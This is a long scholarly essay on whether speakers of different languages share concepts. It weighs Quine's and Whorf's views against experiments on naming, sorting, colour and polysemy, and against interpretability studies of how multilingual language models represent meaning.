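To say that no translation preserves the meaning of "phlogiston", Kuhn has to assume that the term has a definite meaning. Sankey notes that this puts him at odds with Quine, for whom no fact makes a translation correct and so no fact can make every translation incorrect. Quine's objection to Whorf can therefore be made against Kuhn too. Kuhn has a partial defence, because some differences in classification can be seen in what people do. One can observe whether a chemist puts ice and steam in the same category as liquid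 water, but it is much harder to observe whether he thinks of phlogiston as a principle.

If people can learn every term, Quine's challenge no longer threatens understanding between remote peoples, only the lexicographer's dictionary. She could live among the Kalaba speakers until she used the fever sentence just as they do, and then use an essay on fevers, spirits and visits to teach others how to use it. But she still wouldn't be justified in listing "She has a fever" as a synonym for the sentence.

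Kindi thinks a translator could still translate it. In Kindi's view, translating is solving a problem, like replacing a joke with one that works in another language. It can be done well or badly, and it doesn't require carrying unchanging content from one language to another. For a doctor visiting the village, "She has a fever" may be a good solution, whereas an anthropologist recording a ceremony may need to mention the spirit. A translation can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another, although sameness of meaning was never supposed to depend on purpose.

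## Experiments on concepts across languages

Kuhn relied on specialists' writings, but psychologists can study ordinary speakers directly by asking them to name things, sort them or match colours. Their experiments bear on Quine's claim that basic differences between languages often go with differences in conceptual scheme, and on the shared fund that he presumed without citing any studies.

The main problem in designing such an experiment is that people can differ in vocabulary without differing in thought. A *word category* is the set of things that speakers call by one word. Speakers reveal their *non-verbal concepts* by how they group the same things when they aren't asked to name them. Russian speakers, for example, often use one word, *ruka*, for both the hand and the arm, but nobody supposes that they can't tell where the hand ends. Experimenters therefore need to test both naming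 and grouping with the same things.

### Names for containers

In 1999, Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues showed photographs of 60 household containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. They asked the speakers to name each container and to sort the photographs into piles by the containers' overall similarity or function. English speakers mostly divided the containers among "jar", "bottle" and "container", while Chinese speakers used a single word, *ping*, for 40 of the 60. The three groups agreed much more closely in their sorting than in their naming.

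Imai and Mazuka (2007) report in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology* that Malt and her colleagues took this as evidence that people organize concepts in the same way whatever their language. It is at least a clear case of speakers of different languages sharing a conceptual scheme, as far as anyone could measure it. Someone who had only the three sets of names might have concluded that Chinese speakers overlook the difference between a jar and a bottle.

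The result covers a narrow range of objects, however. All three groups buy factory-made goods in similar packaging, so they were familiar with much the same containers. They might agree less about tools or foods that only one of the groups uses. Sorting into piles is also a coarse measure that could miss small differences in how people see the objects.

Eef Ameel, Malt and colleagues later studied Belgians who spoke both Dutch and French. These bilinguals named household objects more similarly in their two languages than monolingual speakers of Dutch and French did. A translator could consult bilinguals to learn which words match, but bilinguals may match two words partly because they have adjusted how they use one to fit the other.

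### Toddlers, objects and stuff

The difference between an object and a substance is more basic than the difference between a jar and a bottle. The pieces of a broken cup are not cups, but each part of a divided heap of sand is still sand. English speakers mark this difference in their grammar. *Count nouns* such as "cup" have plurals and combine with "a" and numbers, unlike mass nouns such as "sand". Whorf thought Hopi had no mass nouns. Quine thought children learn to treat objects and substances differently by learning this grammar. Before that, in his view, a child uses "mama", "water" and "red" in the same way, to respond to something that keeps turning up in experience.

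Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested this idea on two-year-olds in the Boston area, most of whom had little command of count and mass nouns. In a typical trial, the experimenter showed the child a T-shaped metal plumbing part and called it "my blicket". She then offered a plastic T and several pieces of metal, and asked which was the blicket. In other trials, she used a new word for something non-solid, such as a pile of hand cream mixed with gravel, and the child chose between several small piles of the same cream and a single pile of hair gel.

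In the first experiment, 24 children usually chose the plastic T over the metal pieces, but they chose the same cream more often than the pile with the same shape. They tended to match by shape in one kind of trial and by material in the other. If they had just attached a new word to whatever looked most striking, they should have paid attention to the same features in both.

Children might have matched shape and number more often for objects than for substances because the objects had interesting shapes and the piles of substance did not. To test this, Soja and colleagues ran a second experiment with plain objects, such as pyramids and kidney shapes, and arranged the substances in elaborate patterns. Adults confirmed that the substances now had the more complex shapes. Two-year-olds still matched shape and number in 89% of the object trials and 32% of the substance trials. For children about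 half a year older, the figures were 91% and 16%.

The researchers also looked for effects of grammar. Some children heard "a blicket" or "some stad", which gave a clue about whether the noun was count or mass, while others heard "my blicket" and "my stad", which usually gave none. The clue made no significant difference. The researchers then scored how well each child distinguished count nouns from mass nouns in recordings of the children at play. Among the two-year-olds, these scores had almost no correlation with performance in the task (0.06 in the first experiment and 0.04 in the second). In the older group there was a small positive correlation of 0.34, as one might expect if grammar begins to help at that age.

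In a third experiment, 12 two-year-olds saw the same pairs without hearing a new word and chose which to play with. They picked the whole object 65% of the time and the single pile 60% of the time. This preference for whole things is too small to explain the 89%, and children treated objects and substances differently only when someone used a name.

Quine could accept part of this, since he thought that people everywhere notice whole rabbits and so should not be surprised that toddlers notice whole plumbing parts. His deeper claim was that a child who says "rabbit" whenever one appears is not yet referring to individual rabbits, as opposed to some recurring rabbit-like feature of the scene. Soja and colleagues recognized this and offered a further argument. In earlier work, when the alternative was a single whole object of a different shape but the same material as the original, children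 chose by shape much less reliably, 73% of the time in one study and at chance in another. Soja and colleagues concluded that children had rejected the metal pieces so firmly because several pieces cannot be a blicket. In their view, the children understood that the word applied to individual whole objects but were still unsure which objects belonged to the same kind.

This is good evidence that children do not need the grammar of count nouns to take a new word as a name for whole objects, but it doesn't show that they are born with that tendency. Two-year-olds already know many nouns, and other researchers have found that children between 17 and 33 months do not reliably extend names for solid things by shape until their vocabulary is fairly large. The experiment also would not settle what *gavagai* refers to, because someone who translated "blicket" as "blicket stage" could redescribe every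 choice the children made to fit that translation.

Research with younger infants supports the shared fund more directly. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants later looked longer at a broken rod than at a complete one, as if the gap surprised them. Long before they could talk, they seem to have picked out a single moving thing, as Quine said everyone tends to do.

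### English and Japanese speakers

Japanese does not divide nouns into count and mass nouns. To count things, speakers add a *classifier*, a word that supplies the unit, somewhat like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper". If Quine was right about grammar, Japanese children should have trouble distinguishing objects from substances. Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, repeated the task with English and Japanese speakers in four age groups, from two-year-olds to adults. They used substances such as sand in an S shape, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, and complex objects such as a wooden whisk.

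From the age of two, English and Japanese speakers both treated whisks and sand differently, but the two groups differed on things in between, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax. English speakers extended a new word for the wax to other kidney-shaped things, whereas Japanese adults usually extended it to other pieces of wax and Japanese children were divided. For substances, Japanese speakers went by material, while English speakers had no clear preference. Imai and Gentner suggested that everyone distinguishes individual things from substances, but that language influences where people draw the boundary.

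That result is still about words, so Imai and Mazuka presented the same things without a new word, saying only "Show me what's the same as this" or its Japanese equivalent. They tested 14 four-year-olds and 15 adults from each country. In another experiment they gave Americans a new word again, using it as either a count noun or a mass noun. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the original in shape.

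| | Complex objects | Simple objects | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese four-year-olds, no word | 63 | 30 | 9 |
| American four-year-olds, no word | 57 | 45 | 32 |
| Japanese adults, no word | 80 | 27 | 17 |
| American adults, no word | 95 | 73 | 50 |
| American adults, count noun | 93 | 79 | 50 |
| American adults, mass noun | 48 | 15 | 13 |

The adults in the two countries differed by 46 percentage points on simple objects, even though nobody had named anything. The children differed by only 15 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. A difference that emerges after early childhood would fit what John Lucy, who defended Whorf on Hopi time, and Suzanne Gaskins found among speakers of Yucatec Maya. Yucatec also has classifiers, and Yucatec children preferred to sort things by material at age nine but not at seven.

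The last two rows of the table make the difference between the countries look less deep. Americans chose by shape 79% of the time when they heard the word for a simple object as a count noun, but 15% of the time when they heard it as a mass noun, which is below the figure for Japanese adults. So a small change of grammar within English made a bigger difference than the one between American and Japanese adults. American adults can evidently see a lump of wax as an object or as a substance, and their language may affect which they see first. Whorf's claim about habitual thought allows for such an effect, but the effect is much weaker than a difference in what people can conceive.

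Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) argue that language does not affect how people represent objects. On this view, English speakers who hear an unfamiliar noun guess that it is a count noun because most of the nouns they know are count nouns. The speech that Soja and colleagues recorded fits this explanation, since 86% of the nouns used by the two-year-olds in their second experiment were count nouns. Japanese speakers have no such reason to expect a new noun to name an object rather than a material. The two groups may therefore see the wax in the same way but make different guesses about the word.

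The guessing explanation fits the experiments with new words better than it fits Imai and Mazuka's sorting task. But people in that task still had to interpret "what's the same as this", and "what" and "this" may lead English speakers to think of a countable thing. Other researchers found a difference between language groups in five experiments, but not in a sixth that didn't require people to interpret a noun or pronoun. I think guessing is the more likely explanation for most of these results, although it is hard to ask anyone to sort things without using words.

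### Two Russian blues

Colour is easier to test without instructions that favour one answer, because experimenters can ask people whether two patches are identical and time their responses. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, whereas English speakers can call both "blue". In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower squares matched it exactly. All three squares stayed in view, so nobody had to remember a colour.

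Russian speakers distinguished two shades of blue faster when one was *goluboy* (light blue) and the other *siniy* (dark blue) than when both had the same name. English speakers had no such advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they silently repeated a string of digits during the task, but not when they kept a visual pattern in mind. According to Scientific American's *Our Language Affects What We See*, this suggests that people were silently activating the names as they compared the colours.

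Both sides in the dispute over Whorf can cite this result. Russian speakers' vocabulary affected their speed on a task that required no words. But rehearsing a string of digits removed the effect, so the researchers could separate the words' contribution from the rest of colour vision. This counts against the inseparability claim, at least for blue patches.

*Language and Color Perception* reports similar effects in speakers of several other languages. Korean speakers have an advantage at a boundary between two Korean colour words that English doesn't mark, although speakers of the two languages can detect equally small differences in colour. Greek speakers, who also have two words for blue, had a larger brain response than English speakers when the shade of blue changed. People can produce this response without attending to the colour, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely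 on deliberately naming it.

In 2020, Jasna Martinovic and colleagues tested the Russian blues again with their own version of the task and did not find the category advantage. In 2011, Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner could not reproduce a related finding, that colour words affect perception mainly on the right side of the visual field, which sends signals to the half of the brain that usually handles language. Both disputes are partly about how to space the colours. If the two shades on either side of a word boundary look slightly more different than the other pairs, everyone will distinguish them faster, even if names have no effect. This is less likely to explain the result Winawer and colleagues found, because English speakers saw the same colours and had no advantage.

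Words have a clearer effect when people have to remember a colour. Experimenters briefly show someone a shade, then show it again beside another shade and ask which one it was. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that English speakers do better at this when one shade is green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better at the boundaries between their own colour words and not at those between English ones. The proposed explanation is that people combine an uncertain memory of the shade with what they know about the category it belonged to. In the simplest form of this model:

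*remembered shade* = *w* × (shade seen) + (1 − *w*) × (centre of the category)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and it gets smaller as memory gets less precise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that green is centred at 30 on a scale and blue at 70, with the boundary at 50. Someone sees a green at 45 and a blue at 55. If *w* is 0.8, she remembers them as 42 and 58, which are 16 steps apart instead of 10. Two greens at 25 and 35 become 26 and 34, which are 8 steps apart. If her memory is less precise and *w* falls to 0.5, the green and the blue end up 25 steps apart, and the two greens end up 5 apart.

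On this account, a Berinmo speaker and an English speaker may see a shade in the same way but remember it differently, because their colour words supply extra information when memory is poor. The model also helps explain why the effect of language varies so much across experiments, since a person looking straight at a colour needs that information less.

Words could also have a lasting effect on perception. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes a "Russian" and an "English" version of a computer simulation of brain areas. The Russian version developed more distinct patterns of activity for two shades of blue (a dissimilarity score of 11.93, against 7.92 in the English version), while the scores for green were almost the same. This makes it plausible that learning separate words for two shades could make the brain's responses to them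 more distinct, but showing that this happens in people would require studying people.

### Words with several meanings

Colour, wax and containers are a small part of what people talk about, and researchers have also tried to compare whole vocabularies by analysing dictionaries and large collections of text. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* examines the fixed-content assumption that speakers of different languages use different word forms for the same conceptual structure. On this assumption, an English speaker who says "rose" and a Chinese speaker who uses the Chinese word have the same thing in mind.

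One approach is to look at words with more than one meaning. Many languages have a word that means both "moon" and "month", presumably for the same reason Cassirer gave for the Greek *mēn*. If unrelated languages often use one word for the same two meanings, their speakers probably find a natural connection between those meanings. In 2016, Hyejin Youn and colleagues examined the words for 22 basic concepts in 81 languages. The concepts were mainly things in the sky and the landscape, such as sun, moon, stone and water. They listed all the other meanings of those words and drew networks that linked two meanings more strongly the more often they shared a word. The networks had much the same structure for languages from different regions and climates.

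Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, studied 60 basic vocabulary items in 61 languages. They collected 11,841 senses from 3,736 dictionary entries and built a network of 2,941 meanings. Meanings related to body parts, movement and familiar features of things often connected otherwise separate areas of the network. They conclude that the network represents a shared organization of basic human experience.

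Cassirer used the same kind of evidence, but these researchers collected it systematically. Their evidence still has the weaknesses of his examples, and two languages may also share a pattern because speakers of one borrowed it from speakers of the other.

In 2019, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues applied the method to 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages and found more variation. Persian, for example, has a word that covers both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, in the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. Geographically close language families tended to connect emotions in similar ways. In all the families, however, pleasant emotions tended to share words with other pleasant ones, and emotions that excite the body to a similar degree also tended to share words. Quine had tentatively included some inner states in the shared fund. For emotions, people seem to share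 a few broad dimensions but
 group specific emotions under words differently.

### Comparing the neighbours of a word

Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan used text instead of dictionary senses in 2020. They compared words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. A computer program first gave every word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists, so "rabbit" ends up close to "hare". The researchers then measured how well a word in one language aligned with its translation in another:

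1. Find the nearest neighbours of the word in the first language, and note how similar each one is to it.
2. Look up the translations of the word and all its neighbours.
3. Note how similar the translated neighbours are to the translated word.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of similarities.
5. Repeat the process starting from the second language, and take the average.

An invented example with four neighbours of "rabbit" shows what the measure picks up in one direction.

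| Neighbour | Similarity to "rabbit" in English | In language A | In language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hare | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| field | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ear | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| stew | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Correlation with English | | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Language A's similarities are all lower than those in English, but the two languages align perfectly because a correlation depends only on the pattern of similarities. Language B aligns poorly because its speakers often mention rabbits and stew together, though they may still apply their word for rabbits to exactly the same animals as English speakers do.

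Thompson and his colleagues found that words for numbers, quantities and kinship aligned best across languages. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well. Languages aligned better if they were historically related, or if their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

The low scores are compatible with Quine's view that natural kinds such as rabbits and apples belong to the shared fund, though they seem at first to contradict it. Quine was talking about what people notice as one thing, whereas alignment depends on everything people write about it. Two peoples can agree about which animals are rabbits and still say very different things about them. The scores raise the same question as the fever sentence, because the program counts beliefs, recipes and stories about rabbits along with anything that belongs to the meaning of "rabbit", and cannot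 separate the two.

The measure also depends on a list of concepts and their translations. Thompson and his colleagues took theirs from NorthEuraLex, a database in which linguists had entered a word for each concept in each language. The linguists therefore had to decide which words translate each other before the program could measure how well they matched. If they chose badly, the score will be low for that reason alone. Words like *doux* or *aretē*, which have no single equivalent, are unlikely to make good entries on such a list. For kinship, Schneider's objection to genealogical charts can also be raised against the list, so a high score cannot show that the peoples concerned would have drawn up the same one.

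In 2023, Molly Lewis and colleagues partly avoided the problem of translation by analysing English essays as well as Wikipedia articles in 35 languages. The essays came from an English test taken by 38,500 native speakers of those languages, so the researchers could compare how Japanese and Spanish speakers used the English word "rabbit" without translating anything. In both kinds of text, words within a domain, such as animals, had similar relations to one another whatever the writer's language, but relations between domains varied more. The researchers suggest that even fluent writers of English have "semantic accents" from their native languages.

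Lewis and her colleagues also found that concrete meanings vary less between languages than abstract ones, which is closer to what Quine expected. Thompson and his colleagues, however, reported that artefacts and natural kinds align poorly, and the two findings are hard to reconcile except by saying that the teams grouped the words differently and measured different things. The essays are also limited as evidence, since people from different countries may use the same English words differently because of their schooling or what they know about life at home, with little influence from their native language.

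### Differences among speakers of one language

All these comparisons treat the speakers of a language as a group. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues studied how much concepts differ among speakers of the same language. They asked people to compare animals or American politicians, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and to say which features each animal or politician has. They then used a statistical method to group people whose answers were alike, without fixing the number of groups beforehand.

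A sample will usually miss some of the rarer ways of thinking about penguins, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology. Ecologists estimating the number of species in a forest look at how many they have seen only once or twice. If there are many, there are probably others they have not seen at all. Using this approach, the researchers estimated that the meaning of even a common noun has at least 10 to 30 measurably different variants. If 10 variants were equally common, two people chosen at random would share one only a tenth of the time. People also greatly overestimated how many others agreed with them.

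One can object that the differences Marti and colleagues call variants of meaning are differences of opinion. Someone who thinks penguins are heavy and someone who thinks they are light will answer differently, but both know what a penguin is and could settle the matter by weighing one. Marti and colleagues call the differences variants of meaning because their method groups people by all their answers together. A philosopher who wanted to separate meaning from belief would first have to say which answers count as part of the meaning, and Quine thought nobody had a principled way to do this, even for a neighbour who speaks English.

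Differences between speakers of the same language, whatever one calls them, are a problem for the idea that each language has one conceptual scheme. Quine wrote of Kalaba speakers, and Whorf of Hopi speakers, as if all of them divided up the world in the same way. If English speakers differ about penguins, a scheme for English can only be a kind of average. A difference between a Hopi speaker and an English speaker then shows little unless one knows whether it is larger than the usual difference between two English speakers.

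In Imai and Mazuka's study, American adults chose by shape 73% of the time for simple objects and Japanese adults 27%, but the standard deviation in each group was about a third of the whole scale. With so much variation, some Americans very likely sorted these objects as a typical Japanese participant did. Language still helps predict how a person will sort, and a group difference of that size can be real even if not every speaker shares it. But it looks more like a difference between two overlapping groups than between two conceptual schemes.

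### From shared concepts to the same content

On the evidence so far, Quine was largely right about the shared fund. Infants pick out whole moving bodies before they can speak, and speakers of languages with quite different grammars distinguish objects from substances and see much the same similarities among bottles and jars. His claim that differences in language go with differences in scheme has less support in the areas researchers have tested best. They have found effects of language on speed, memory and first impressions, but several of these weaken or disappear under slightly different conditions. However, psychologists have tested colours and lumps of wax much more thoroughly than spirits or forces. Both of the latter were on Quine's list, and he would have expected the largest differences there.

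Further experiments could extend this to illness. Psychologists could give Kalaba and English speakers descriptions of people who are shivering, people who have offended a spirit, and shivering people who have offended a spirit, and ask them to sort the descriptions or recall them later. The psychologists would learn how far each group relies on symptoms and how far on causes. If the Kalaba speakers grouped together every case involving a spirit, they would really differ from most English speakers, but the lexicographer would still have to decide whether that difference belonged to the meaning of the fever sentence.

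A lexicographer could call two expressions synonymous if speakers of the two languages differ over them no more than speakers of one language differ among themselves. *Lapin* and "rabbit" would probably pass. The rule is practical, and it would give comparative synonymy the sort of criterion that Quine said it lacked. But Malt's study of containers shows how much the result would depend on the test. Chinese and English speakers sorted photographs of containers in much the same way, but they used *ping* and "bottle" for plainly different sets of containers. The lexicographer would have to decide which task measures meaning before she could apply her rule.

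## Whether multilingual language models hold shared content

Naming and sorting are both kinds of behaviour, and a lexicographer has to choose between them because she cannot directly observe what a speaker means. Researchers who study language models can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A *language model* is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Many models learn from dozens of languages and translate well between them. If they translate by keeping one content and changing the words, as the fixed-content assumption suggests, something inside the model should stay the same when the language changes.

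### Reading and altering representations

Thompson and his colleagues compared words using lists of numbers called *vectors*. A program can learn these by adjusting the numbers until they help it predict which words occur nearby. A language model starts with a vector for each *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, and passes it through a series of *layers*. Each layer changes the vector based on the preceding tokens, and the vector that leaves the last layer determines which token the model predicts. The vectors in between are the model's representations of the text. Researchers can read one of these with the *logit lens*, which treats it as if it had come from the last layer and checks which token it would predict. They can also alter it, for example by *patching*, where they copy a vector from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Reading a vector shows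 that it contains some information but not whether the model uses that information, which altering the vector can show.

### Matching vocabularies without a dictionary

Researchers first looked for shared content in word vectors that programs had learned from each language separately. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vectors for different languages, even English and Vietnamese, were arranged in similar ways. They used 5,000 known translation pairs to map one language's vectors onto another's. A few years later, others tried to find such a mapping without any known pairs.

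An invented case shows why this can work. A program has processed English and Kalaba texts separately. In English, "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.9, as do "milk" and "bread", and every other pair has 0.1. Four Kalaba words, *suri*, *tolo*, *beni* and *maka*, show the same pattern. Of the 24 ways to match the English words with the Kalaba ones, 8 preserve all the similarities, because either Kalaba pair can go with "cat" and "dog", and the words within each pair can be swapped (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

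Now suppose the pattern is less regular. "Milk" and "bread" have a similarity of only 0.8, and "cat" and "milk" have a similarity of 0.3 because people write about cats drinking milk. Kalaba again has the same pattern.

| English pair | Similarity | Kalaba pair |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.9 | *suri*, *tolo* |
| milk, bread | 0.8 | *beni*, *maka* |
| cat, milk | 0.3 | *suri*, *beni* |
| any other pair | 0.1 | any other pair |

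The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 shows which pair goes with which, and leaves 4 matchings. The similarity of 0.3 then identifies one word from each pair, so only one matching remains, in which *suri* means "cat" and *beni* means "milk".

This gives a translator some evidence that Quine's linguist did not use, since a manual that swapped "cat" and "bread" would disturb the pattern. The evidence doesn't rule out his proxy functions, because the program matches words with words and would get the same result if *suri* were true of cat stages. The program also returns the best available match even when it is a poor one. If *suri* named a household spirit that guards the door with the dog and receives offerings of milk, the program might still translate it as "cat".

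Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, tried this on real languages. They gave each word a vector of 300 numbers learned from Wikipedia and kept the 200,000 most frequent words in each language. Then they looked for a rotation that would lay one language's vectors over the other's. A rotation turns all the vectors together, so it leaves the similarities within a language unchanged. To find a rough rotation, they trained a program to tell rotated English vectors from, say, Spanish ones, and adjusted the rotation to make that as hard as possible. They then took pairs of frequent words that were each other's closest match as a provisional dictionary. They put the English vectors of these pairs in a table *X* and the Spanish ones in a table *Y*, and chose the rotation *W* that minimized the overall distance between *WX* and *Y*.

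"Word Translation Without Parallel Data" reports a test of 1,500 words in each pair of languages, after one language's word vectors were rotated to align with the other's. When the rotation was found without a dictionary, the closest match was a correct translation for 81.7% of words from English to Spanish, 44.0% to Russian and 32.5% to Chinese. When it was found using a dictionary of 5,000 words, the figures were 81.4%, 51.7% and 42.7%. Chinese scored much lower than Spanish even with a dictionary, so finding the rotation was not the only difficulty. The English and Chinese vectors also seem to have been arranged less alike than the English and Spanish ones.

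For English and Italian, Conneau and colleagues got 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia but 45.1% with vectors from another collection of web pages, and they attribute most of the gap to the texts. Wikipedia's editions cover many of the same subjects in the same style, so some of the shared content came from what people were writing about.

### Where the method failed

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, repeated the procedure with more languages. They also tried a simple aid, starting from words spelled the same in both languages. The table shows the percentage of English words whose closest match was correct.

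| From English to | No starting pairs | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

The researchers also drew networks linking common words to their nearest neighbours. The two networks had different shapes even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations.

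The zeros don't show a remote conceptual scheme. Finns and Greeks live much as other Europeans do, and there is no reason to think that their concepts differ more from English speakers' than Hungarians' concepts do. Finnish has more than ten grammatical cases, so the uses of one English noun are spread over many Finnish forms, and Søgaard and colleagues suspect that this sort of grammar causes much of the trouble. Chance also played a part, since Greek, Finnish and Estonian did as well as Turkish in about one run in ten.

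The method is less reliable for distantly related languages. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, found that the more distantly two languages are related, the less alike their sets of vectors are in shape. According to Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, existing methods scored 0% on many distant pairs, including English and Japanese. Their method scored between 13.64% and 55.53% for English with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. The speakers' concepts were the same in both cases, so a score of zero shows at most that one procedure could not find a match. *IsoVec* (2022) adds that alignment tends to fail when both the languages and the subject matter differ, which is where people most need an automatic dictionary.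 Quine's lexicographer, who has no dictionary of Kalaba and no Kalaba encyclopaedia, would be in that position.

### English in the middle layers

A model that learns many languages together does not need a separate step to align them afterwards. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, translates between languages. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* (flower), to translate into Chinese.

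They used the logit lens to follow the vector at the end of this prompt. In the largest version of the model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave no sensible word for the first 40. It gave the English word "flower" from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word took over only in the last ten layers. The same thing happened when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that involved no other language.

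Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers form a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They think it is too simple to say that the model translates everything into English first, because much of each vector in those layers lay in directions that had little effect on the next token and that the logit lens cannot detect. On this view, the model's concept of a flower is biased towards the English one, but the model does not turn *fleur* into an English word before processing it further.

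The choice of words limits the evidence for a lean. The researchers needed Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, and ended up with 139, mostly nouns. This requirement excluded any Chinese word without a neat English equivalent.

### Swapping the concept and keeping the language

Reading the vectors cannot establish whether the concept and the language are separate parts of them. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by patching a smaller Llama-2 model with 32 layers. One prompt asked for a German word to be put into Italian, and another asked for a different French word to be put into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. If the first prompt is about a book and the second about a lemon,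 the results look like this:

| Layer at which they copied the vector | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle row, copying the vector changed the language but not the concept. To change only the concept, the researchers copied the vectors at the word to be translated instead of those at the end of the prompt. The model then produced the Chinese word for "book".

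Both results would also be possible if the model had a separate concept of a book for each language and a way of converting one into another. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for one concept over five languages. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

*vector for "book" in a language* = *concept part* + *language part*

If the concept part is the same in every language, averaging leaves it unchanged and blurs only the language part. If each language has its own concept, averaging should produce a mixture that the model cannot use. Averaging raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, and the researchers found the same improvement in five other models.

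The average of five languages included Chinese, the language of the answer, which may have helped. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment the model wrote usable French definitions from averages that did not include French.

Even so, averaging shows only that the concept parts are close together, not that they are identical. If the German and Russian concepts of a book differed slightly, their average would still be nearer to the Chinese word for "book" than to any other Chinese word. The model only has to choose a word, so a small difference in content would rarely change the choice. In Quine's terms, the experiment supports comparative synonymy.

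Dumas and colleagues also swapped "language" only in the sense of whatever makes the model write in Italian instead of Chinese. Quine accepted that words and syntax vary, and doubted only that remote languages share a content. The patching results therefore support the fixed-content assumption for books and lemons, but they do not test his claim that a word's meaning is inseparable from its speakers' beliefs. A model could use a single vector for "fever" in two languages even if nothing in the vector distinguished what the word means from what people believe about fevers.

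### Models with another centre, or none

If the shared content depended on English, models trained less heavily on English should lack it. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 with Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages. They used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. In all the models, a sentence's vector was more similar to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence, especially in the middle layers.

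Under the logit lens, Llama-3's middle layers favoured English tokens when the model processed Chinese text, while Baichuan-2's favoured Chinese tokens when it processed English text. In BLOOM, no language dominated, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3 uses this common space. They subtracted its vector for "Bad" from its vector for "Good" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued a Spanish or Chinese text. This made the continuation more positive, about as effectively as using the Spanish or Chinese words did.

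Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, controlled the diet themselves. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English varying from 90% to 20%, and one model on the other four languages alone. Inside each they looked for *features*, recurring patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and scored how evenly each feature was active across the five languages:

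*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of a feature's activity that falls in one language, and the researchers scaled the result from 0 to 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one divided equally between Arabic and French scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1. The score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without any English showed the same pattern.

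This makes it unlikely that a shared space is really just English. Harrasse and colleagues go too far in calling it a fundamental property of the architecture, since their own four-layer models did not show the pattern. A high score also means only that a feature is active in every language, and the feature could in principle respond to different things in each.

However, the parts of the network that chose words like "the" and "a" were mostly specific to each language. In one model, Arabic features linked *qalb* (heart) with an older sense of the word, change or turning, a connection English speakers have no reason to make. The models also did worse in Arabic, partly because tokenization split Arabic words into fragments that the first layers had to put back together. Low scores in a less favoured language can therefore result from how its written words are split, as well as from differences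 in concepts.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports similar evidence from a commercial system, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and for opposites became active each time and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If models shared features only to save space, one would expect larger models to share less.

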